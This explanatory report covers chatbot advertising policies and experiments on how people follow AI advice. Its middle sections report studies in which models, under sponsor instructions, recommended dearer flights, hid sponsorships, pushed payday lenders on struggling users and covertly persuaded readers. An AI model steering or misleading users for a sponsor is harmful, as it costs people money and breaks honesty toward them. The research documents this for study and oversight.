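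Almost all of these results come from a single session, but Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after the conversations than those with the neutral one and had stronger intentions to act on its advice, but they were not significantly more certain of their views. They also became almost as inclined to take personal questions to the chatbot as to friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

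## Advice from chatbots when someone else pays

Advertising could move a chatbot's answers towards what a third party sells, whether or not the user wants it, whereas flattery moves them towards what the user already wants. The effect of advertising depends largely on whether the advertiser buys a place beside the answer or influence on the answer itself.

### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

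OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT to logged-in adults in the United States on February 9, 2026, and later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. For example, someone who asks for recipe ideas may see an advertisement for a grocery delivery service beneath the answer (Axios, *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) promises that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased".

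ChatGPT's low-cost Go plan, at $8 a month, carries advertisements. The Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Education plans have none, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads debut as agencies test influence over clicks*. OpenAI has said it will always offer a plan without advertisements, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that the company left open whether it would add them to other paid plans.

Friedler and colleagues, working with Ro Encarnación, set up 91 ChatGPT accounts posing as different kinds of people to find out who sees ads. Accounts with lower-income profiles were more likely to receive ads, and most of the ads were for consumer goods, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The gap may be wider among real users, since people with less money are presumably less likely to pay for an ad-free plan.

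Besides bidding on search terms, advertisers can write short descriptions of when a buyer might want their product, and ChatGPT matches these to conversations. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* bases its figure on 401,000 prompts that the company ran in May and June 2026. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because Evertune sells brand tracking and chose the prompts from 12 categories that it follows for brands.

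*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI accepted some health and finance advertisements and had revised its advertising rules four times since March. Bad advice in these fields can do serious harm, and users can seldom judge it. OpenAI sets the limits on these advertisements itself and can easily loosen them.

Other providers have made different choices about advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their official policies as of May 2026. Google can place advertisements above, below and, in some markets, inside AI Overviews, the generated answers on its search pages. Microsoft shows them in Copilot's search and answers. Anthropic promises not to show sponsored links next to conversations with Claude, let advertisers influence Claude's responses or include product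 placements that users didn't ask for. The paper found no official documentation of paid advertising inside the Gemini app or Grok, xAI's chatbot. In January, two days before OpenAI announced its plans for advertisements, Google said it had no current plans for them in the Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

### Beside the answer or inside it

The man with the twelve-year-old car asks a chatbot whether to repair or sell it. The chatbot recommends the repair, and an advertisement for a used-car dealer appears underneath. He may click on it, but the dealer's money hasn't affected the advice. If the system prompt instead tells the model to favour partner dealers where suitable, the chatbot may recommend selling, and he cannot see that the dealer's payment changed the advice.

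OpenAI's commitment, taken literally, excludes the second arrangement. But it allows a slower influence that involves no instruction and no particular advertiser. In the earlier example, a free user who clicked on 1% of the advertisements brought the provider a profit of $3 a month. If a new version of the chatbot steers conversations slightly more towards purchases, and clicks rise to 1.1%, the profit rises to $3.90. A company that compared versions by revenue would release the new one, although no advertiser had paid for any answer. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it considers advertising revenue when choosing between versions. If it does, answers could unintentionally start to favour advertisers, just as they unintentionally became more flattering in April 2025.

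Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much more instructing a chatbot to promote products affects people's choices than giving those products a prominent position. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose a book from a real catalogue to receive after the experiment. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

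| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

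(The last column counts people who noticed no bias as zero.)

Listing sponsored books first had a small effect, which the researchers could not distinguish from the effect of the search page. When they told the model to persuade people, the share who picked a sponsored book more than doubled. The distinction OpenAI draws is therefore important, at least for shopping. An advertisement under an answer is less prominent than the first place in the chatbot's own list of suggestions, and even first place changed few people's choices.

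The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so choosing one was not a mistake. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, but most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. To find out whether paid advice leads to worse decisions, researchers need to study choices in which one option is clearly better.

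### How models handle a conflict of interest

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven situations in which a chatbot could serve either its user or the company that runs it. The chatbot might recommend the more expensive of two equal products, interrupt a purchase to propose a sponsor's product, or praise that product more than it deserves. It might leave out that someone has paid for the recommendation, or hide an unfavourable fact such as a higher price. It might also send the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself, or recommend a sponsor that would harm the user. The researchers drew the list from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation and from American law on deceptive advertising.

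In most of the tests, the model acted as a booking assistant for a travel company that earned a commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested giving priority to those airlines but did not require it. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers varied the sponsors at random, so that a model's bias for or against particular airlines would not affect the results, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

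Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The table gives approximate averages for four of the best-known models.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Raised a sponsored flight when the customer had chosen another | Left out the sponsorship when it did so | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% | over 60% |
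| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 28% to 90% | 98% | 0% to 1% |

The range for Claude in the third column is wide because the paper's text and table give different figures. In the payday-loan test, the user was in serious financial trouble, and the model was instructed to promote short-term, high-cost lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude almost never recommended the lenders. Other models did in most conversations, even though that condition should have ruled it out.

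Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers, but the models favoured sponsors in other ways. When Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the customer's own choice about 95% of the time. Sponsors were chosen at random, so the sponsored flight should have been the better one at most half the time. The newer models usually stated the price but often left out the sponsorship. A chatbot can thus mislead a customer with accurate facts, much as truthful sycophancy did in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

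Models also treated customers differently. They recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose circumstances suggested wealth and to 49% of the others. To see what drove the choice, the researchers varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's funds from $400 to $200,000, then fitted the recommendations to the formula

log odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission earned

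Here α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the customer's loss and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain. An extra $500 counts as 0.1 for someone who has $5,000 and as 0.0025 for someone who has $200,000. Most models had a high α and responded to the customer's loss, but they responded less consistently to the commission. They seem to have favoured the sponsor mainly because the prompt suggested it, and not in proportion to what the company would earn. (A model that nearly always recommends the sponsor has little room to respond to a higher commission, so the estimates of γ may be too low.)

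Models only partly adjusted their recommendations to the customer's wealth. They still recommended the expensive flight 21% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheap one, and 32% of the time when the customer could afford neither.

The travel blog View from the Wing objected, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the models had simply followed instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one for a traveller. The objection is right about consumer products, because Wu and colleagues created the conflicts with a prompt, and their results are not evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok steers its own users towards sponsors. But following instructions doesn't explain why models given the same suggestion differed so much, or why most of them recommended lenders that the prompt allowed them to recommend only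 for the user's benefit. The tests are most relevant to companies that build assistants on someone else's model, because a travel site can write such a prompt today.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro with successors such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, which may behave differently. More advanced models did not reliably treat customers better in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families, and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the other four.

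The role a company assigns to a model may matter as much as the model itself. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma examine this in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), cited in *Ads for Agents* (2026). Its subtitle uses the term "role-induced sponsorship bias", meaning that a model favours a sponsor because of whom it is supposed to be working for. Wu and colleagues tested something similar by telling models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models shifted in the expected direction, though often not all the way. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended sponsored flights more often under almost every version of the instructions, frequently above 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended them much less often whatever it was told. An instruction to put users first therefore can't be relied on until it has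 been tested on the model in question.

Users can also change what chatbots recommend. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a replication on twelve models, in which a user's request of about thirty tokens removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The request did not solve the problem of harmful products, because someone who asks only which payday lender to use still gets a comparison of payday lenders.

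It is harder to establish how often consumer chatbots favour a sponsor or a familiar brand. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, points out that in most earlier studies, researchers sent their own queries to models through an API instead of using the apps that consumers see.

### Two index funds, one of them worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a correct answer. Of their 3,700 participants, 2,300 acted as investors, and most of the rest played advisers or banks. Each investor decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and only then saw the fees of two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and took 3%.

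The performance of the index can't affect which fund is better, because both funds multiply the same growth by

(investment − purchase charge) × (1 − final fee)

For an investment of 45 units, Fund A gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 and Fund B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.83. For 100 units, Fund A gives 89.18 and Fund B gives 91.18. Fund A is better for investments of up to 66 units and Fund B for 67 or more, regardless of how the market performs or how much risk the investor likes.

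Some investors then consulted a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini. When the researchers asked this model which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, but in the experiment they told it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. Other investors consulted a person who would earn a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

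| Adviser | Better fund chosen when the adviser promoted it | Better fund chosen when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| A financial adviser by profession | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Most investors chose correctly under one set of instructions to the model, but most chose wrongly when those instructions changed. Averaged over both sets of instructions, about 61% of investors chose correctly with the chatbot that had no stated owner and 63% with the bank's, compared with 64% of those who had no advice. Even a capable adviser therefore did not improve choices on average when its recommendation depended on a random sponsor. The chatbots influenced investors more than lay advisers did, both toward the correct choice and toward the wrong one. The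 comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors had a professional adviser.

Being good at the task did little to protect investors from bad advice. Among those who had put in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did so after a chatbot had promoted the worse fund. Some of them may have been right for a superficial reason, since Fund B was better for this group and also had the lower percentage fee, which people often compare. Investors who had put in less had the most to gain from honest advice. They chose correctly only 28% of the time without advice, but between 74% and 86% of the time when a chatbot promoted the better fund.

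Under the experiment's payment rule, someone who invested the full amount in the worse fund lost about 6 pence on average, and nobody's expected loss reached 10 pence. Most investors sent the chatbot a single message, which was reasonable with so little money at stake. People might check more carefully before committing their savings. But real funds have more complicated fees, and a small annual difference in fees can take a large sum from a pension over thirty years.

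Investors rated their satisfaction with the chatbot that had no stated owner at 4.08 out of 5 when it had promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one, a statistically reliable difference. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt a review of the advice, but a provider that saw only an average of 3.75 would conclude that its customers were fairly content.

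### Why disclosure may not protect users

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might benefit from their choice, but this knowledge made no measurable difference. They didn't know which fund would earn the bank its bonus or how large the bonus was. The experiment therefore shows that a general notice about a conflict of interest does not help, but it did not test whether naming the sponsored fund would.

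With such a vague notice, following the chatbot could even be reasonable. An honest chatbot would be right 99% of the time. One that always promotes the bank's fund would be right half the time, since the researchers had chosen the fund at random. If p is the probability that the chatbot is of the second kind, its recommendation is right with probability

0.99 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 0.99 − 0.49p

An investor who thinks either kind equally likely should expect the recommendation to be right 74.5% of the time, which is better than the 64% that people achieved without advice. Ignoring the chatbot is better only if p is above about 72%. For those who invested larger amounts and would have been right 88% of the time on their own, the threshold is only about 23%, so many of them relied on the chatbot too much if they seriously suspected it. But few people know how their own judgement compares with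 an adviser's. A real bank also has more reason to promote its expensive funds than its cheap ones, so its sales pitch would be right less than half the time.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, people can correct for flattery because they know their own opinion and therefore which way the advice is slanted. They can't correct for the influence of a commission if they don't know which option pays it.

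In the e-book experiment, the warning and the "Sponsored" labels only slightly lowered the share of readers who chose a sponsored book, and the difference was not statistically significant. These readers knew what the chatbot was promoting, but the label gave them no reason to reject a book that the chatbot had just described as perfect for them, and no information about the books the chatbot didn't recommend.

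Many people don't notice the advertising. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its answers. It guessed each user's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation, then chose a suitable match from a list of 6,556 products, brands and organisations. A question about a holiday could produce an itinerary that included a particular brand. The researchers assigned 179 people to a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or advertisements with a disclosure.

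Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements. They often saw that the chatbot mentioned products but didn't think of this as advertising. Very few clicked on the notice. Some asked the chatbot about the advertisements, which would help only if it answered truthfully. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements, perhaps because naming a specific product makes advice sound more concrete. When participants learned about the practice, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

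A provider therefore has a commercial reason to make such advertisements hard to notice. In Zhang and colleagues' model, competition limits advertising only if users notice the advertisements. In the e-book experiment, only 22% of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported any bias, and chatbot users were more satisfied on average than people who used the search page.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement at four points in the same answer and collected 18,576 judgements of the results. People generally liked a version less if its advertisement was easier to notice. When the advertisement carried a sponsorship label, their preference shifted towards placing it at the end, where ChatGPT puts its advertisements. An advertisement there intrudes less on the answer but may also attract less attention, so an advertiser may be willing to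 pay more for a place within the answer.

Legal rules could protect people in ways that labels can't. Greubel and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but not whose interests it serves. Financial rules are stricter. European investment firms must act in their clients' best interests even if a machine gives the advice, and American brokers can't meet the equivalent duty through disclosure alone. Greubel and colleagues propose barring firms from recommending a product when an equivalent one is never worse and sometimes better, unless they can document a reason specific to the client. This rule would have caught every wrong recommendation in their experiment, but it would be hard to apply to flights, novels or used cars, where no formula determines which option is better.

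### What an ad-free subscription avoids

Someone who pays for a chatbot without advertising sees no advertisements and, if the provider keeps its word, gets no answers that third parties have paid to influence. Anthropic's policy rules out both. The provider also has no incentive to steer conversations towards a click on an advertisement, but it still has a reason to keep subscribers happy, which can encourage harmful flattery.

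An ad-free plan protects users less if the company also sells advertising. If OpenAI ever chose models partly for their effect on advertising revenue, subscribers who used the same models would get the same altered answers, even though they saw no advertisements.

Sellers can also influence a chatbot without paying its provider. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes earlier tests in which AI shopping agents changed their choices substantially and predictably when researchers altered prices, ratings, the order of products or the wording of descriptions. In another study, changing only an item's title made recommendation systems show it more often. A chatbot that searches the web for the best used car reads text written by dealers, who can word it to influence the chatbot. Some of the outside tools that chatbots connect to also insert advertisements into the data they return, a practice that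 *Ads for Agents* sets out to measure.

Other products built on the same model as an ad-free chatbot also may not be impartial. Claude 4.5 Opus resisted the suggestion to favour sponsored flights better than most models. But when Salvi and colleagues explicitly told five models, including Claude, to promote certain books, they found no significant differences in how well the models persuaded people. A customer who talks to a shop's assistant is relying on the shop's instructions, whichever company trained the model.

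## Experiments on following correct and incorrect advice

A chatbot's answer may be wrong because a sponsor paid for it, because it flatters the user or because the model made a mistake. The harm depends partly on whether the user notices. Ordinary use provides little evidence about this, since researchers seldom know which answers were right. In experiments, they pick questions with known answers, make the chatbot right on some and wrong on others, and compare people's final answers with those of a group that has no chatbot. People who rely on the chatbot appropriately should answer more accurately than the unaided group when it is right and no less accurately when it is wrong.

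### Puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

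In the first of their three experiments, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a university laboratory. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions chosen at random made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. On any other subject it behaved normally.

People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% if it was wrong. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. These figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Confidence was not measurably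 lower among people whose chatbot had been wrong more often.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. The 79.8% figure is weaker evidence of surrender than it seems, because the chatbot's wrong answer was also the one people tend to think of first. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents, then asked the chatbot and got the same answer, counts as having followed it.

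Comparison with the unaided group gives an estimate of how many mistakes the chatbot caused. On puzzles where it was wrong, access lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people with access consulted it on 52.8% of these puzzles. If access affected accuracy only when people consulted the chatbot, each consultation lowered accuracy by an average of 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. Out of 100 people who received a wrong answer, about 80 repeated it, so about 53 of them would probably have been wrong anyway and the other 27 would have been right without the chatbot. By the same calculation, consulting the chatbot when it was right raised accuracy by about 46 points.

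People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced the ratings.

### How often a chatbot can be wrong before it does harm

The two rates of following show how many mistakes a chatbot can make and still be worth consulting. Let e be the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose that everyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one, and that everyone who rejects a correct answer gets the puzzle wrong. Someone who consults the chatbot is then right with probability

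0.927 × (1 − e) + 0.202 × e = 0.927 − 0.725e

where 0.202 is the share of wrong answers that people rejected. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, this person solves 85% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for someone working alone. The benefit shrinks as e rises and disappears at about 65%, where the formula gives 46% too.

The first assumption is a little generous, because some people who rejected a wrong answer replaced it with another wrong one. Using the whole group's average accuracies avoids this assumption and gives almost the same threshold, since 0.710 − 0.395e equals 0.458 when e is 64%. The chatbot in the experiment was wrong only about half the time, which is below that threshold, so people with access to it solved more puzzles than those without it, about 51% compared with 46%, although they followed most of its mistakes.

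The threshold is so high because people find these puzzles hard. The table shows by how many percentage points consulting the chatbot would change the accuracy of people with different abilities if they all followed its advice at the rates from the experiment.

| Chatbot's error rate | Accuracy after consulting it | Change for someone who gets 46% right alone | Change for someone who gets 70% right alone | Change for someone who gets 90% right alone |
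|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | +47 | +23 | +3 |
| 5% | 89% | +43 | +19 | −1 |
| 10% | 85% | +40 | +15 | −5 |
| 25% | 75% | +29 | +5 | −15 |
| 50% | 56% | +11 | −14 | −34 |
| 65% | 46% | 0 | −24 | −44 |

The same chatbot can thus help a beginner and harm an expert. For someone who is right 90% of the time without it, the threshold is an error rate of only about 4%. The last column probably exaggerates the harm, since experts should recognise more of the chatbot's mistakes.

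### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle, which served as the comparison. On that puzzle, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

The time limit did not make people consult the chatbot more often, but it made the chatbot's correct answers more useful. Among people who used it at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which it was right, far more than people with unlimited time solved alone. They solved only 12.1% of the puzzles on which it was wrong. These people chose to use the chatbot, so they may also have differed from the others in ability. Participants who consulted the chatbot under time pressure showed little sign of telling good advice from bad. They gave its answer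 67.4% of the time when it was correct and 72.3% when it was wrong.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether payment and feedback would help people judge the chatbot's answers. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the correct ones, so they were better at judging the answers and not merely more likely to reject them.

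| Group | Accuracy without the chatbot | Accuracy when the chatbot was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Error rate at which access stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 69% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% |

The last column is calculated as before. The threshold is lower in the second row because these people did much better on their own, even though they were also better at spotting mistakes. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, they solved 63.3% of the puzzles, about as many as without it. A chatbot that makes many mistakes is thus most helpful to people who wouldn't otherwise have tried very hard.

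Shaw and Nave changed payment and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. This matters because people outside the laboratory, such as the car owner, often have a lot at stake but get little feedback. Some researchers have therefore tested tools that prompt users to check an answer before they accept it.

### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

People who don't know something can also decline to answer, which is often the best decision when a mistake has serious consequences. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5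 Flash, answered the questions incorrectly almost every time.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do on search pages.

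| Experiment | Declined to answer without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, with payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, with payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

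People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right. Some of their wrong answers replaced admissions of ignorance, but others must have replaced correct answers that they would have known or guessed without AI.

In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 30 and people answered 28% of the questions correctly, so their confidence was fairly realistic. With AI, confidence rose to 76 while accuracy fell to 10%. Payment did not significantly reduce confidence among people with AI.

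Payment did make people more careful in other ways. In the fourth experiment, it reduced average requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and participants gave more correct answers. Since they got no feedback after each question, the result suggests that payment alone can modestly improve reliance. At the average rates in this experiment, a paid participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, a large loss relative to the study's basic payment of 30 pence.

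Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating the questions to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know it was usually wrong. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought the answer was more likely to be right than wrong, and people who had usually received correct facts from chatbots could reasonably think so about a question on a famous film. The experiments are good evidence that people fail to notice when a chatbot is answering questions outside its competence, but weaker evidence that people are careless, since careful users with the same information might also have trusted the answers.

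The researchers chose the questions to make the chatbot err, but some newer models did much better on them. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question, about the vehicle that a character drives in an Italian comedy, but often answered the others correctly. No one has yet tested how often people would decline to answer if the advice were usually correct. With such a chatbot, declining less often could be an improvement.

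*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment in which 440 people became less confident in their own judgements when advice labelled as coming from AI disagreed with them. Confidence fell furthest among those who rejected the advice. The advice probably lowered confidence here because participants had a judgement of their own for it to contradict, while many of those who answered the film questions had none. A chatbot may therefore make people more confident when they have no opinion and less confident when it contradicts the one they have, whether or not it is right.

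### What people think of the advice and what they do with it

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes (2023) ran two experiments to test whether people who distrust AI resist its advice. Participants played an investment game in which their choices affected their pay, with 138 people playing 32 rounds in the first experiment and 578 playing 26 rounds in the second. They said whether they preferred an AI or a human adviser and then received advice from one or the other. Musso reports in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that participants in this game gave AI and human advice similar weight, even if they had a preference.

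Investment experiments can also measure partial reliance, which the puzzles can't. A puzzle with one right answer leaves no sensible compromise between 5 cents and 10 cents, but an investor who holds 40% in shares and is advised to hold 60% can settle on 50%. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pension plans revised a portfolio after an AI recommended either an aggressive or a conservative one. The typical person who revised made about half of the recommended change, along with other changes that the AI did not suggest. People usually move less than that toward an adviser's recommendation, typically about a third of the way, according to a review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite.

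Whether moving halfway toward the advice is right depends on the adviser's accuracy. If the investor's and adviser's estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, their average has half the error variance of either, and going halfway is best. If the adviser's error variance is only a quarter of the investor's, the investor should give the advice a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%, so going halfway is under-reliance.

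The pension experiment provides some evidence of under-reliance. Participants who wrongly believed that their original portfolio was better than the recommended one changed it as much as the others did, but less of the change followed the advice. Those with less efficient portfolios, meaning a lower expected return for the risk, made larger changes without ending significantly closer to the recommendation. An adviser can therefore have a lot of influence on decisions without improving them. In this experiment, the advice changed how much risk people took, and of what kind, even when it didn't improve the return they could expect for that risk.

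*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that the opposite can also happen. Participants decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. Everyone knew that the lottery was real. Some participants first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided without a discussion. The analysis included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

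People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The AI also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with 65 for the humans. Yet the differences in donations were not statistically significant. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

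The evidence that the AI's advice had no effect, compared with no advice, is only moderate. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if the advice made no difference as they were under the alternative the researchers specified. The reported statistics are compatible with anything from a £10 fall in the average donation, a third of what people gave without advice, to a £1 rise.

An average can also stay the same when individual decisions change, for example if people with opposite initial leanings move towards each other, as they did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Maier and colleagues couldn't test for such convergence against the group without advice, because they didn't ask that group for an initial leaning.

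The AI may have had so little effect because it adjusted its recommendation to the listener. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in every one of 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what participants wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans, and never openly challenged them. An adviser that does this will seem trustworthy but change few decisions. Because there is no correct amount to give, however, the experiment can't show whether people would have been right to follow a firmer recommendation.

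In these experiments, people did not always rely more on advice they trusted more. The investors gave similar weight to advice from a source they had not preferred, and the donors praised an adviser that had no detectable effect on what they gave. But Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed more of its mistakes. Trust seems to matter more when people are looking for a fact they lack than when they are deciding what they want.

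### Correct answers that users fail to get

The puzzle experiments gave a ready-made answer to anyone who asked. In everyday use, people also have to describe their situation well enough for the chatbot to find the right answer, and then pick that answer out of a longer reply. An earlier trial of health advice showed how much can go wrong in these two steps.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever method they would normally use at home.

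When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than people without a chatbot. Users often left out important details, and the chatbots often mixed correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so people had trouble telling which to believe.

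The earlier formula should therefore use the error rate in real conversations, which may be far higher than the rate on a test. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions about symptoms the user leaves out. But a provider would not find this out by testing its chatbot only on complete, well-written questions.

### What happens when the help stops

Regular help from a chatbot could make over-reliance worse by weakening the skills people need to recognise wrong answers. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks as they tried to identify false news stories from headlines and images. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that participants were 21% more accurate while a chatbot was helping them. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new stories without help was 15 percentage points lower than before the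 study, though about a quarter of them thought they were improving.

MIT News describes no comparison group that went a month without AI, which would be needed to rule out other explanations. For example, the later stories may have been harder, or people may have lost interest after judging similar material for weeks. The researchers also had only about 50 validated news items. The decline fits other evidence, such as an observational study cited by Shaw and Nave, in which doctors who had become used to AI in colonoscopies performed worse without it. Neither study shows how long such a decline lasts.

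The effect may depend on how the chatbot helps. Valdemar Danry, one of the two lead authors, told MIT News that chatbots that give direct answers are more likely to encourage reliance, while those that ask guiding questions better help people learn to judge for themselves. The questions slowed people down at first but were associated with better independent judgement later.

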